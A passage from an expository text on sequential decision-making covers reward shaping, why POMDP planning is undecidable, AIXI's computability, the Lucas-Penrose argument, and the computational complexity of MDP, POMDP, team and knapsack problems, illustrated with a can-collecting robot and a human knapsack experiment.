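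This helps show which changes to a reward are safe. Suppose the engineer encourages the robot to keep its battery high by giving it a bonus of 5 for every step that ends with a high battery. The best policy is now to stand still with a high battery, which is worth 60, while searching and recharging is worth about 58.5. The bonus has changed the goal. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues showed how to add such encouragement without changing the goal. Under their method, the robot gains 4.5 when its battery goes from low to high, but loses 5 when it goes from high to low and 0.5 for each step that it stays high. With a discount factor of 0.9, these amounts add up to −5 for every run that starts with a high battery and 0 for every run that starts with a low one, whatever the robot does, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

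Goals written as Markov rewards allow value iteration, but limits and logical formulas can express goals that Markov rewards cannot. An engineer who wants to combine two goals should combine their descriptions and solve the problem again, because combining the behaviours that suit each goal can give a different result. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that can fetch a large cheese by way of a small one on the left or a small one on the right. If it averages the two routes, it walks straight to the large cheese and misses both small ones.

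The axioms suggest several tests for whether a reward has the intended meaning, though Abel and Ho do not offer one themselves. An engineer can run each test before training by asking the person whose goal it is a few questions.

| What to ask | Answer that signals trouble | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two outcomes is better? Does a small improvement to one settle it? | "I can't say", both times | Keep the objectives apart and let a person choose among the results |
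| What chance of a rescue would be acceptable for 100 more cans? | "None, however small" | Write a limit instead of a price, unless a large penalty will do |
| Does the preference survive if both options get the same chance of a third outcome? | It reverses | Look for a hidden budget or a dislike of variation |
| Does the preference between two histories survive if a different step comes first? | It reverses, or a preference appears where there was none | Add the earlier step to the state |
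| How do you rank these five policies, including the bad ones? | The order differs from that of their computed values | Correct the reward or the ranking before training |

The last question is the most useful because it tests the whole table at once. Suppose the manager would rather have a robot that always waits than one that searches until its battery runs flat and it needs a rescue. Starting from a full battery, the first policy is worth 10 in the table and the second is worth 14.38. Waiting ranks higher only if the penalty for a rescue is more than about 6.9 cans. The manager agreed to a penalty of 3, so they have to change either the penalty or their preference.

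## Finding out whether any algorithm can solve the problem

Once the manager and the engineer agree on the rewards, a computer can do the rest for the robot's table, because value iteration works for every finite MDP with a discount factor below 1. But some families of problems have equally clear options and rewards, and no algorithm can solve them.

### One coin or a sealed box

The simplest example comes from the halting problem. Suppose a programmer has written a program called Tester. Given the text of any program and an input for it, Tester always stops, and correctly prints either "halts" or "runs forever". Someone else could then use Tester to write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of a program and does the following:

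1. It uses Tester to find out whether that program would halt if its input were its own text.
2. If Tester prints "halts", Contrary goes into an endless loop.
3. If Tester prints "runs forever", Contrary stops.

When Contrary is given its own text as input, it runs forever if Tester prints "halts" and halts if Tester prints "runs forever". Tester is wrong in both cases, so no program can correctly determine whether every program halts on a given input. Running a program will eventually show that it halts, if it does, but cannot show that it runs forever, because a program that has run for a year may still stop the next day.

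Suppose a host shows a player the text of a program and offers either one coin now or a sealed box that holds two coins if the program ever halts and nothing otherwise. The options and payoffs are clear, and chance plays no part. But an algorithm that made the better choice for every program would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

As with the formulas of first-order logic, the proof applies to the whole family of offers and doesn't rule out a program that gets a particular offer right. For example, an offer might concern a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program will never stop, but nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. Even so, either a program that always prints "coin" or one that always prints "box" makes the better choice. For any finite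 collection of offers, there is also a program that gets them all right, because it can simply store the right answers.

A small change can make the family decidable. If the box paid only for programs that halt within a million steps, the player could find out whether it pays by running the program for that long. A player can also choose by expected value. Someone who gives the program a 30% chance of halting expects 0.6 coins from the box and should take the coin. This method is sensible, but it will sometimes pick the worse option.

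### Hiding the battery level

The robot's table has only two states, so nothing like this can happen as long as the robot can tell which state it is in. Real robots often can't tell. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) describes an office robot that can check for mail only when it is in the mail room, and even there its sensors sometimes miss the mail.

Suppose the can-collecting robot has only a battery gauge that reads "high" or "low" and is right 85% of the time. This makes its problem a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. To define one, the engineer adds to the MDP a list of possible signals and the probability of each signal in each state. The robot must also be able to choose any action at any time, so we assume that recharging a full battery wastes one step and earns nothing.

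The robot can no longer base its choice on the state, but it can use a belief, which is a probability for each state. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, give the general rule for updating a belief. For the robot it comes to this:

new belief in s′ = P(reading | s′) × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × old belief in s, divided by the total of this product over all s′

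Suppose the robot starts with a battery known to be full and searches once, and the gauge then reads "low". Before the reading, the battery was high with probability 0.8. A high battery gives a false "low" with probability 0.15, so the product for "high" is 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12. For "low" it is 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.17. The probability that the battery is still high is therefore 0.12/0.29, or about 0.41. If the gauge had read "high", that probability would have been about 0.96.

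The right action for a given reading can therefore depend on what came before. The next table compares four simple rules with the best policy for a perfect gauge.

| Rule | Value from a full battery |
|---|---|
| Always search | 14.38 |
| Search on "high", recharge on "low" | 14.57 |
| The same, but always search straight after a recharge or rescue | 15.34 |
| The same, but always search twice after a recharge or rescue | 15.41 |
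| Best policy with a perfect gauge | 16.95 |

A robot that only follows its gauge does hardly better than one that ignores it. Remembering the last recharge helps much more. The fourth rule beats the third because a "low" reading after a single search is wrong 41% of the time, so another search is worthwhile.

A POMDP is an MDP whose states are beliefs. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, and each new reading can lead to a new one, so the engineer can't list them all in a table and check every row.

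### Planning without seeing the state

In 1999, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP with an infinite horizon, whether some policy does better than a given threshold. Their proof, published in a fuller version in 2003, uses probabilistic automata, which Michael Rabin introduced in 1963.

A probabilistic automaton has finitely many states and reads a string of letters. Each letter moves it to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter and the current state. The score of a string is the probability that the automaton ends in an accepting state. Fijalkow (2017) points out in *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata* that this is a POMDP without signals. The letters are the actions, and because the agent learns nothing along the way, its policy is a string it could choose at the start.

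Fijalkow's proof begins with a puzzle by Emil Post. Each tile has a row of binary digits at the top and another at the bottom. The player, who has unlimited copies of every tile, tries to lay tiles side by side so that the whole top row matches the whole bottom row. Suppose tile A has 1 over 101, tile B has 10 over 00, and tile C has 011 over 11. The order A, C, B, C then gives 101110011 in both rows. No algorithm can tell for every set of tiles whether such an arrangement exists, because for any program one can design tiles that match only if they spell out a complete run of the program up to the moment it halts.

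Three steps turn the puzzle into a question about planning.

1. An automaton can turn a row of digits into a probability. It tosses a fair coin before each digit. On heads it stops, accepting if the digit is 1 and rejecting if it is 0. On tails it goes on to the next digit, and it rejects if there are none left. It therefore accepts 101 with probability 1/2 + 0 + 1/8 = 0.625. Two different rows that both end in 1 always have different probabilities.
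2. A second automaton compares the two rows. Half the time it runs the first automaton on the top row, and half the time it runs it on the bottom row with acceptance and rejection swapped. Its probability of accepting, x, is exactly 1/2 if the rows match. Tile A alone gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.375 = 0.4375.
3. A third automaton runs two independent copies of the second, and accepts only if the first copy accepts and the other rejects. This has probability x(1 − x), which is 1/4 when x is 1/2 and smaller otherwise. For tile A it is about 0.246.

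An agent that lays tiles without seeing the automaton's state can succeed with probability at least 1/4 if and only if the given instance of Post's puzzle has a solution. An algorithm that could always tell whether the agent can do this could also tell whether any instance of the puzzle has a solution.

Fijalkow uses another construction to magnify the gap between 0.246 and 0.25, showing that the difficulty is not limited to very fine comparisons. Suppose a plan succeeds with probability x. At the start of a round, a hidden coin toss puts the agent on the left or on the right, and the agent then carries out the plan n times. On the left, a failure sends it back to the start, while on the right, a success does. If the agent is still on the left after all n attempts, it wins, and if it is still on the right, it loses. Otherwise it plays another round.

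When x is 0.51 and n is 100, the agent is about 55 times as likely to finish on the left as on the right, so with enough rounds it wins about 98% of the time. A larger n can bring this as close to 100% as desired. But if no plan has an x above 1/2, the agent can never win more than half the time. Even an algorithm that could only distinguish near-certain success from an even chance or worse could therefore determine whether any plan has an x above 1/2. That problem is also undecidable, so no such algorithm exists.

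Anne Condon and Richard Lipton first proved a result of this kind in 1989. Fijalkow and colleagues explain that this result implies that no algorithm can distinguish POMDPs in which the best chance of reaching a target is above 2/3 from those in which it is below 1/3.

In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011), Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk report a more direct construction for long-run averages, by Madani and colleagues. It turns any program into a POMDP without signals whose average rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the program halts, exactly one policy earns nearly 1 on average, and every other policy earns nearly 0. Even a rough estimate of the best average would therefore show whether the program halts.

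Whether any algorithm can solve the problem depends on how the agent counts its rewards. The table below combines these results with those surveyed in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026).

| What the agent maximises | Can an algorithm decide whether some policy is worth more than a given number? | Can an algorithm approximate the best value as closely as desired? |
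|---|---|---|
| Expected reward over a fixed number of steps | Yes | Yes |
| Expected discounted reward, without end | No | Yes |
| Expected total reward, without end or discount | No | No |
| Long-run average reward | No | No |
| Probability of ever reaching a target | No | No |

Slightly different questions about the same POMDP can have different answers. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that can wait or commit. Each wait may move the agent from an unready state to a ready one, but it can't tell which state it is in. Committing when ready reaches the target, and committing too early rules it out forever. If each wait has an even chance of making the agent ready, committing after ten waits succeeds 99.9% of the time. Waiting longer can bring the probability of success arbitrarily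 close to 1, but no policy reaches 1. An algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy reaches the target with probability 1, but no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether policies exist that come arbitrarily close to 1.

Both questions become decidable if the engineer limits how much memory the policy may use. This restriction is reasonable because every real robot has limited memory. But the answer then applies only to policies within that limit, and a slightly larger memory might allow a much better policy.

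### What discounting rescues

Discounting makes the distant future unimportant, so a planner can ignore it at a known cost. The robot's rewards are never larger than 3 in size, and its discount factor is 0.9. Everything it earns after the first n steps can therefore add or subtract at most

3 × (0.9ⁿ + 0.9ⁿ⁺¹ + …) = 30 × 0.9ⁿ

For n = 55 this is about 0.09, so ignoring everything after 55 steps changes no policy's value by more than 0.1. Only finitely many sequences of actions and readings can occur in 55 steps, so only finitely many rules assign an action to each sequence of readings. A computer can in principle evaluate them all. The best rule for 55 steps, continued in any way afterwards, is within 0.2 of the best possible value, because ignoring the later steps can make the chosen rule look up to 0.1 too good and the truly best rule up to 0.1 too bad.

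An engineer who wants a smaller error can choose a larger n. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.1 per policy requires 797 steps. Without discounting, no cut-off is safe, because a policy may do nothing useful for any number of steps and then reach its target. But choosing a discount factor just to make the problem computable would replace the manager's goal with a different one, as the previous section explained.

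The exact comparison stays undecidable even with discounting. According to *Bisimulation Metrics for Weighted Automata* (2017), this is true even when all the states look the same and no reward is negative. Suppose a company will buy the robot only if its best value is more than 15.5 cans. If the best value is 15.6, a close enough approximation will show that it exceeds 15.5. If it is exactly 15.5, every approximation leaves open that the value is slightly higher or lower, and the company could go on computing forever, like someone waiting for a program to halt. The company can avoid the problem if it accepts an error of a tenth of a can.

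Latha and colleagues show that the same pattern holds when the engineer doesn't know the transition probabilities exactly. In a robust POMDP, the engineer gives a range, such as 0.7 to 0.9 for the chance that a search leaves a high battery high, and wants a policy that does well even under the worst values in that range. They prove that this is equivalent to a game against an opponent who picks the probabilities. With discounting, an algorithm can approximate the best guaranteed value, even if the goal includes a penalty for variance. It is still an open question whether the exact comparison is decidable with such a penalty.

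Other researchers look for types of POMDP in which algorithms can handle even endless, undiscounted goals. Fijalkow calls an undecidability result "merely an invitation to refine the model". In 2026, Fijalkow and colleagues proved that an algorithm can approximate the chance of reaching a target if the agent, once it knows the state, never loses track of it. This result covers a well-known puzzle in which an agent listens at two doors to find out which one hides a tiger, because the tiger stays where it is while the agent listens. It doesn't cover the can-collecting robot, which can be certain that its battery is full but unsure after one search.

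*The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) shows that long-run averages can also be approximated in "revealing" POMDPs, in which the agent is sure to learn the exact state sooner or later. An engineer might use this result by having the gauge run an exact self-test now and then. Changing the hardware in this way could make the planning problem solvable when a better program could not. A doctor who cannot see inside a patient doesn't have this option.

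### An agent for every computable environment

All these problems start with a known table of probabilities, but Marcus Hutter proposed an ideal agent, AIXI, that does not need one. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) presents AIXI as a way to solve artificial intelligence with unlimited computing power.

AIXI starts by considering every environment that a program could generate. For the robot, these would include the table from the first section, a version in which the battery ages, and one in which the office closes after a thousand steps. AIXI gives each environment ν a weight w(ν), which is larger for environments that a shorter program can describe, and predicts by the weighted mixture

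ξ(observations and rewards | actions) = Σ w(ν) × ν(observations and rewards | actions)

As observations come in, AIXI gives more weight to the environments that predicted them well. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under this weighted mixture. It makes no Markov assumption and doesn't need the engineer to list the states, but it still needs a reward and finite lists of actions and possible observations.

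AIXI is not computable, and Leike and Hutter ask how far from computable it is, using a weaker standard called limit computability. A function is limit computable if some program keeps producing preliminary answers that eventually settle on the correct one, though nobody may be able to tell when this has happened. Even the halting problem is limit computable. The player can write "coin" on a slip of paper, run the program, and change the word to "box" if the program halts. The slip will eventually show the right answer for every program, but the player can never be sure that "coin" is final.

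Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI, as usually defined, fails even this weaker test. One reason is that two actions can have exactly the same value. Either action will then do, but a program that can only approximate the values may never establish that they are equal. The other reason is that some programs in the mixture stop producing observations at some point, as if the agent had died. The usual formula for AIXI's value includes only futures in which this never happens, so computing it requires knowing which programs produce observations forever.

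Both obstacles can be removed. The agent can settle for any action within a small margin ε of the best. It can also work out values one step at a time, much as in the Bellman equation, so that rewards received before a program stops still count. With these two changes, Leike and Hutter obtain a near-optimal version of AIXI that is limit computable. If the agent knows its environment, and the environment is computable, near-optimal actions are fully computable. This is consistent with cutting off the horizon, since AIXI is then incomputable because the agent doesn't know its environment, not because of the length of the future.

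On one view, any ideal of a perfect agent must be limit computable, because otherwise it could not guide practical research. Limit computability is still a fairly weak recommendation, since a robot has to act at a particular moment, and a limit-computable agent may give bad answers for any length of time before it settles.

In 2025, Cole Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues extended the limit-computable approach to several agents that have to predict one another. They constructed a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy, as well as the best responses of agents that are uncertain which strategies in the class the others use. Other work has produced programs that can run, by replacing "every computable environment" with a much smaller class. The best-known example, from 2011, averages over a restricted family of prediction models and samples possible futures. It learned to play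 a simplified Pac-Man. The 2026 results on restricted POMDPs also give up generality to get an algorithm.

### Winning strategies and best choices that no program can find

Even a single, fully specified problem can lack a computable solution, though the coin-or-box example might suggest otherwise. Rabin showed this in 1957 with a game that has infinitely many possible moves. Every play has a clear winner, and one player has a winning strategy, but no program can carry out that strategy.

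One version of the game uses compressible numbers. A number is compressible if some program less than half as long as its binary digits prints it. A computer can list all such numbers, in no particular order, by running all programs in parallel and noting what they print. Anna names a number i, Ben names j, and Anna then names k. Anna wins if the k-th number on the list is i + j. A referee can check this by running the computer until it has listed k numbers.

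Ben can always win. There are too few short programs to print all the long numbers, so infinitely many numbers are incompressible, and Ben only has to choose j so that i + j is one of them. But no program can find such a j for every i. Suppose Ben had one, and let i be a 1 followed by a million zeros. Another program could then compute i, use Ben's program to find j, and print i + j, which has more than three million binary digits. This program would be only a few lines longer than Ben's, so i + j would be compressible and Anna would win. If Ben's program is itself very long, Anna can start with a larger i.

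This is consistent with the earlier point about single offers. Ben's strategy must include a reply to each of infinitely many opening moves, so even one game involves infinitely many choices.

Alain Lewis proved a related result about economics in 1985. A choice function picks the best options from each menu that a consumer might face. Lewis showed that even under favourable conditions, no algorithm can compute such a function for the spaces of goods that economists use. As an illustration, each program could have a catalogue that always offers an apple and includes luxury item number k only if the program halts at exactly step k. Anyone can check whether a given item is in the catalogue. But a shopper who wants the best item has to know whether the catalogue contains any luxury item at all, which requires solving the halting problem.

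Neither result is a problem for someone choosing from a menu of twenty dishes, but they matter more for economic theory, because economists often assume that consumers choose optimally from infinite sets without explaining how they could do it.

### Can people decide what machines cannot?

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that the human mind is more than a machine. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, published in 1989 and 1994. One of his versions resembles the halting proof. Suppose a program called Checker contains every sound method that mathematicians have for proving that a program never halts. Checker takes the text of a program and stops only if it has proved that the program would run forever when given its own text.

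If Checker runs on its own text, it can never stop, because stopping would mean it had proved that it never stops. That conclusion would be false, and Checker's methods are sound. Anyone who follows this argument knows that Checker runs forever on its own text, which Checker can never prove. Penrose concludes that no program can contain everything mathematicians can understand.

Hilary Putnam replied that the reader has proved only that if Checker is sound, it runs forever on its own text. A program can prove this too. To prove that Checker does run forever on its own text, the reader has to know that it is sound, and perhaps nobody can know this about a program complicated enough to match a mathematician. Paul Benacerraf concluded that the argument shows at most that if people are machines, they cannot find out which machines they are.

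Turing had raised another objection in 1947, that the theorems apply to machines that never make mistakes, whereas mathematicians do make them. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct their errors, and that he is concerned with what they would accept after careful thought. This is a fair answer about careless slips, but it assumes an idealised mathematician whose considered judgements are always sound, which is the kind of premise Putnam questioned.

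Attempts to determine which programs halt give little support to the idea that people have a special ability to do so. In 2024, an online collaboration finished determining which five-state, two-symbol Turing machines halt when started on a blank tape, but it needed large computer searches and a computer-checked proof. The behaviour of one six-state machine depends on a number problem similar to the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to prove for decades. This doesn't refute Penrose, who is talking about what is possible in principle, but a player facing the sealed box can't consult any human expert known to do better than every program.

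Simon took the opposite view to Lucas and Penrose. In a letter from 2000, which Velupillai (2010) prints in *Foundations of Boundedly Rational Choice and Satisficing Decisions*, he called Turing computability "an outer boundary" and said that any theory requiring more was irrelevant to human rationality. He placed several stricter boundaries inside it, beginning with the amount of computation that the hardest cases require and ending with what people manage in experiments. He thought most decisions are already far too complex for people to handle exactly. The problem of the robot with the unreliable gauge is well within the outer boundary, because finding a near-optimal policy requires looking only 55 steps ahead. But with two possible readings at each step, there are about 36 million billion sequences of readings.

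## Working out how much computing the solution takes

A program could plan for the robot with the unreliable gauge by going through all 36 million billion sequences of readings, but another program might find the same policy with far less work. Complexity theory studies the least time and memory that any algorithm needs to solve a problem, including algorithms nobody has thought of yet, and how quickly that amount grows with the size of the input.

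The rate at which the number of steps grows with input size usually matters more than the speed of the computer. Suppose a computer carries out a billion steps per second. On an input of size 60, an algorithm that needs n³ steps finishes in about 0.0002 seconds, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes 37 years. On a computer a thousand times faster, the n³ algorithm can handle inputs ten times as large in the same time, but the 2ⁿ algorithm can only go from inputs of size 60 to size 70. Theorists therefore call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. This definition is rather generous, since it includes algorithms that need n⁵⁰ steps.

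### Five classes of problems

Theorists sort yes-or-no problems into classes by the resources that a solver needs. As with the shortest route, a threshold turns a problem of choice into a yes-or-no problem, such as "Is any policy worth at least 15 cans?" Finding the highest value is at least as hard, because anyone who has found it can compare it with 15. The five classes that matter most for planning are:

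- P: a solver can find the answer in polynomial time.
- NP: if the answer is yes, a solver with the right hint can confirm it in polynomial time.
- PSPACE: a solver can find the answer with a polynomial amount of memory and as much time as it likes.
- EXP: a solver can find the answer in exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps.
- NEXP: if the answer is yes, a solver with the right hint can confirm it in exponential time, and the hint may be exponentially long.

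Packing a bag shows how a hint helps. Suppose a traveller has ten items, each with a weight and a value, and a bag that holds up to 265 in weight. The traveller wants to know whether some selection worth at least 370 fits. A friend suggests three items that weigh 97, 52 and 116 and are worth 141, 74 and 160. The traveller only has to add these up to see that the answer is yes, because the total weight is 265 and the total value is 375. Without the hint, the traveller might have to try many of the 1,024 possible selections.

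The robot with the gauge is an example of a problem that needs little memory but too much time. With three actions and two readings at each step, there are about 6 × 10⁴² possible sequences of actions and readings over 55 steps. A program that works through them one at a time needs to store only the current sequence and a few running totals, but it would not finish in any practical amount of time.

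Each class on the list contains the ones before it. Theorists have proved that P and EXP are different, so at least one of the steps from P to NP, from NP to PSPACE and from PSPACE to EXP must add new problems. Nobody has proved which, although most experts believe that P and NP differ.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. If the problem also belongs to the class, it is complete for that class. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP.

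### How hard the standard planning problems are

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) classifies MDPs and POMDPs. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) gives results for MDPs described by features, such as "the battery is low" or "there is mail", instead of a list of states. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) covers teams whose members see different things. The table also includes policies with limited memory and the knapsack problem, which is the problem of choosing items under a limit on weight or cost.

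| Decision problem | Exact conditions | Proved difficulty | Does a polynomial-time algorithm exist? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDP with all its states listed | Fixed number of steps, discounted reward without end, or long-run average | P-complete | Yes | Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis |
| Knapsack | Whole items; is some selection within the limit worth at least K? | NP-complete | Not if P ≠ NP | Bossaerts and colleagues |
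| POMDP, policies with a fixed amount of memory | Can the agent reach a target with probability 1, or arbitrarily close to 1? | NP-complete | Not if P ≠ NP | Asadi and colleagues |
| POMDP, all policies | Fewer steps than states | PSPACE-complete | Not if P ≠ PSPACE | Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis |
| MDP described by features, limited steps | The agent sees the state; the number of steps is polynomial in the length of the description | PSPACE-complete | Not if P ≠ PSPACE | Littman and colleagues |
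| MDP described by features, unlimited steps | The agent sees the state; policies may be of any size | EXP-complete | No | Littman and colleagues |
| Team of two or more agents | Shared reward; each agent sees only its own signals; fewer steps than states | NEXP-complete | No | Bernstein and colleagues |

The limits on the number of steps are important, because several of these problems become undecidable without them.

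For discounted MDPs, one polynomial-time method is linear programming, which finds the best values that satisfy a list of inequalities. For the can-collecting robot, it minimizes v(high) + v(low) while keeping each value at least as large as every expression inside the maximum in its Bellman equation. This gives five inequalities, one for each action in each state. Value iteration also works, but it slows down as the discount factor approaches 1. Raising the factor from 0.9 to 0.99, or from 0.99 to 0.999, multiplies the number of rounds by about ten.

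The problem is P-complete, which also suggests that running many processors in parallel would not speed it up much in the worst case. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* proves that parallel processors would help a great deal if the outcome of every action were certain.

### Thirty robots

An MDP is tractable when the input is a complete list of states. But suppose a company has 30 can-collecting robots that share one charging station. The fleet can be described in 31 lines, one for each robot and one for the rule that only one can charge at a time. The state of the fleet consists of all 30 battery levels, each with two possible values, so there are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, states. Each additional robot adds one line to the description and doubles the number of states.

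Storing one value for each joint state takes about 8.6 gigabytes, which many laptops can manage, but computing the values is harder. If all the robots search, any joint state can follow any other, so a straightforward round of value iteration has to add up 2³⁰ terms for each of 2³⁰ states. At a billion additions per second, this takes 37 years for just one of the fleet's joint actions. For 60 robots, the values alone would fill about 9 billion gigabytes.

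A running time polynomial in the number of states is therefore little help to the engineer, whose 31-line description produces 2³⁰ states. A better algorithm can help with particular fleets. But no algorithm can solve every MDP described by features in time polynomial in the length of the description, because the general problem is EXP-complete and P and EXP have been proved to be different.

A large number of states does not by itself make a problem hard. If every robot had its own charging station, the engineer could solve the two-state table once and use the same policy for all 30. Starting with full batteries, the fleet would then earn about 508 cans, 30 times the value for one robot. The engineer has to consider the robots together only because they share a station.

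Boutilier and colleagues survey algorithms that use such independence. Their example of an office robot has six features: the robot's location (five possibilities), the laboratory's tidiness (five levels), and four yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee. These make 400 states, but fetching coffee doesn't affect the mail, so a planner can often ignore most of the features. They remark that operations researchers have less trouble with the number of states, because an analyst usually designs a compact model by hand and leaves out what seems irrelevant.

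Even writing down the solution can be a problem, since a policy for the fleet may be a table with a billion rows. So Littman and colleagues also ask whether there is a short plan that works well enough. In their example of building a sand castle, digging a moat succeeds half the time. Building the castle succeeds half the time if there is a moat and a quarter of the time if there isn't. If the plan has only two steps, building twice succeeds about 44% of the time, while digging and then building succeeds only 37.5% of the time.

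This calculation is easy with two features, but with fifty features and fifty steps, a plan can turn out in an enormous number of ways. The plan's value is the total probability of the ways that succeed, so checking even a short plan may take too long. This makes a plan a poor hint, unlike a list of items for the bag. Littman and colleagues show that finding a good fixed sequence of actions is complete for the class NP^PP, which lies between NP and PSPACE.

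### Teams whose members see different things

Suppose two robots share a charging station and each can read only its own battery. If both go to the station, they block each other. A robot with a low battery should go if the other is likely to stay away, but that likelihood depends on the other robot's policy and readings.

A planner for a single robot can work backwards and choose the best action for each history of readings separately. With two robots, changing what one does after one history can change what the other should do after every history it might have seen, so the planner has to judge the two policies together. If there are two possible readings and ten steps, each robot has 1,023 histories after which it must choose an action. With three possible actions, the number of joint plans has 977 digits.

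Bernstein and colleagues use a tiling puzzle to prove that team problems are this hard. The puzzle gives the width of a square board, some types of tile, and rules about which types may lie next to each other. The solver must say whether the tiles can cover the board. A width of one million takes only seven digits to write, but the board then has a trillion squares.

The puzzle can be turned into a task for two agents who cannot communicate. A referee picks two squares at random, gives one to each agent, and asks which tile lies there. The agents lose points if they name different tiles for the same square, or if they name tiles that the rules don't allow on neighbouring squares. Neither knows which square the other was given, so they can be sure of losing no points only if they have agreed beforehand on a correct tiling of the whole board.

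The referee has to be part of a fairly small decision problem, and remembering both squares would require too many states. The referee therefore remembers only one binary digit of each square's position and later asks the agents to repeat the positions in full. Since the agents don't know which digit the referee will check, they have to repeat every digit correctly.

Because P and NEXP are different, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for teams. If EXP and NEXP are also different, which is likely but unproved, the worst cases take more than exponential time. Giving the two robots a radio may remedy this. If they can exchange their readings instantly and without penalty, they become a single agent that sees both batteries, and their problem is an MDP with four states.

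### Policies with little memory

Asadi and colleagues determine the complexity of the questions about POMDPs that become decidable when a policy's memory is limited. Deciding whether some policy reaches a target with probability 1 is EXP-complete without a limit on memory, but NP-complete with a fixed amount. Deciding whether policies can come arbitrarily close to probability 1 is also NP-complete when the amount of memory is fixed.

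Their agent, which must wait until it is ready and then commit, can do surprisingly well without memory. It can't count its waits, but it can commit with probability 1% at each step and wait otherwise. If each wait has an even chance of making it ready, it reaches the target about 98% of the time, and a smaller probability of committing brings this closer to 100%. A hint for the general problem only needs to specify which actions the agent should take with ordinary probability and which it should take much more rarely.

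Deciding whether a policy with little memory can succeed with at least a given probability, such as 0.9, seems harder. The best policy may choose actions at random, and its chance of success is then an algebraic expression in the unknown probabilities of its choices. Asadi and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It is not known whether that problem is in NP.

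For POMDPs that run for a fixed number of steps, *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (2000) shows that requiring a small policy lowers the difficulty from PSPACE-complete to NP^PP-complete. Restricting memory therefore helps, but it doesn't make these problems tractable unless P = NP.

### Hard problems with easy instances

All these results concern the worst case, which is how an algorithm must perform on the most difficult inputs of each size. The inputs that an engineer is likely to have may be easier. The knapsack problem is NP-complete, yet a computer can solve the traveller's problem with a table of 2,650 entries. The table has a row for each item and a column for each weight from 1 to 265. Each entry is the highest value the traveller can get within that weight from the items up to that row, and the computer works it out from the row above. This method becomes slow only if the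 weights are very long numbers, because each further digit in the weight limit multiplies the number of columns by ten.

*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* makes the same point about planning. It shows that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee near-optimal policies for every POMDP. It also says that existing algorithms will be fast and close to optimal on many instances. An engineer can still use such an algorithm, but may have to judge it by testing.

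Researchers have found that the hardest instances of several NP-complete problems lie within a narrow range of some measurable property. Bossaerts and colleagues report that little is known about where everyday decisions fall, although many of the real-world instances studied are difficult. Belonging to an NP-hard family is therefore not enough to show that a particular decision is intractable.

### People packing a bag

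The traveller's ten items come from an example by Bossaerts and colleagues:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 31 | 141 | 46 | 30 | 74 | 105 | 119 | 160 | 59 | 71 |
| Weight | 21 | 97 | 32 | 21 | 52 | 75 | 86 | 116 | 43 | 54 |

An obvious method is to pack the items with the most value per unit of weight first. The items are already in this order, so the traveller packs items 1 to 5, for a value of 322. This leaves room for a weight of 42, but item 9 weighs 43. The best selection is items 2, 5 and 8, with a value of 375.

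In an experiment that Bossaerts and colleagues describe, participants solved problems of this kind with 10 to 12 items. They had five minutes for each problem and could try out selections on a screen that displayed the total value and weight. Their pay depended on how close they came to the best answer. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty with a program that tries every group of k items as a start and fills the rest of the bag by the obvious method. The difficulty is the smallest k for which the program finds the best selection. When k is 0, the obvious method is enough. For the ten items above, k is 3.

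About 77% of participants found the best selection when k was 0, but only about 7% did when k was 4. They put more effort into the harder problems and still did worse. An earlier study with the same problems had similar results. The number of participants is not given with the percentages, so it is hard to judge how precise they are.

Bossaerts and colleagues conclude that computational complexity affects human choices. Their experiment shows that people find some instances much harder than others of nearly the same size, but the problems are far too small to show the explosive growth that makes a family intractable. A computer can check all 4,096 selections from 12 items in an instant. The measure k also describes how badly the obvious method fails, and participants tended to begin with that method. They almost never used up their five minutes, which suggests that many of them stopped because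 they thought they were done. Stopping early may have lost them little value. For example, packing items 1, 2, 4 and 8 misses the best selection but still gets 362, about 97% of the best value.

### Uncertainty about the result of a calculation

Bossaerts and colleagues also argue that computational difficulty creates a kind of uncertainty that Savage's theory leaves out. They compare two sets of ten securities, each of which pays one dollar or nothing. In the first set, chance determines which securities pay, and the investor receives 30 signals about each one, each correct with probability 0.7. If the investor starts with even odds and 21 of the 30 signals are favourable, the odds that the security pays rise to about 26,000 to 1.

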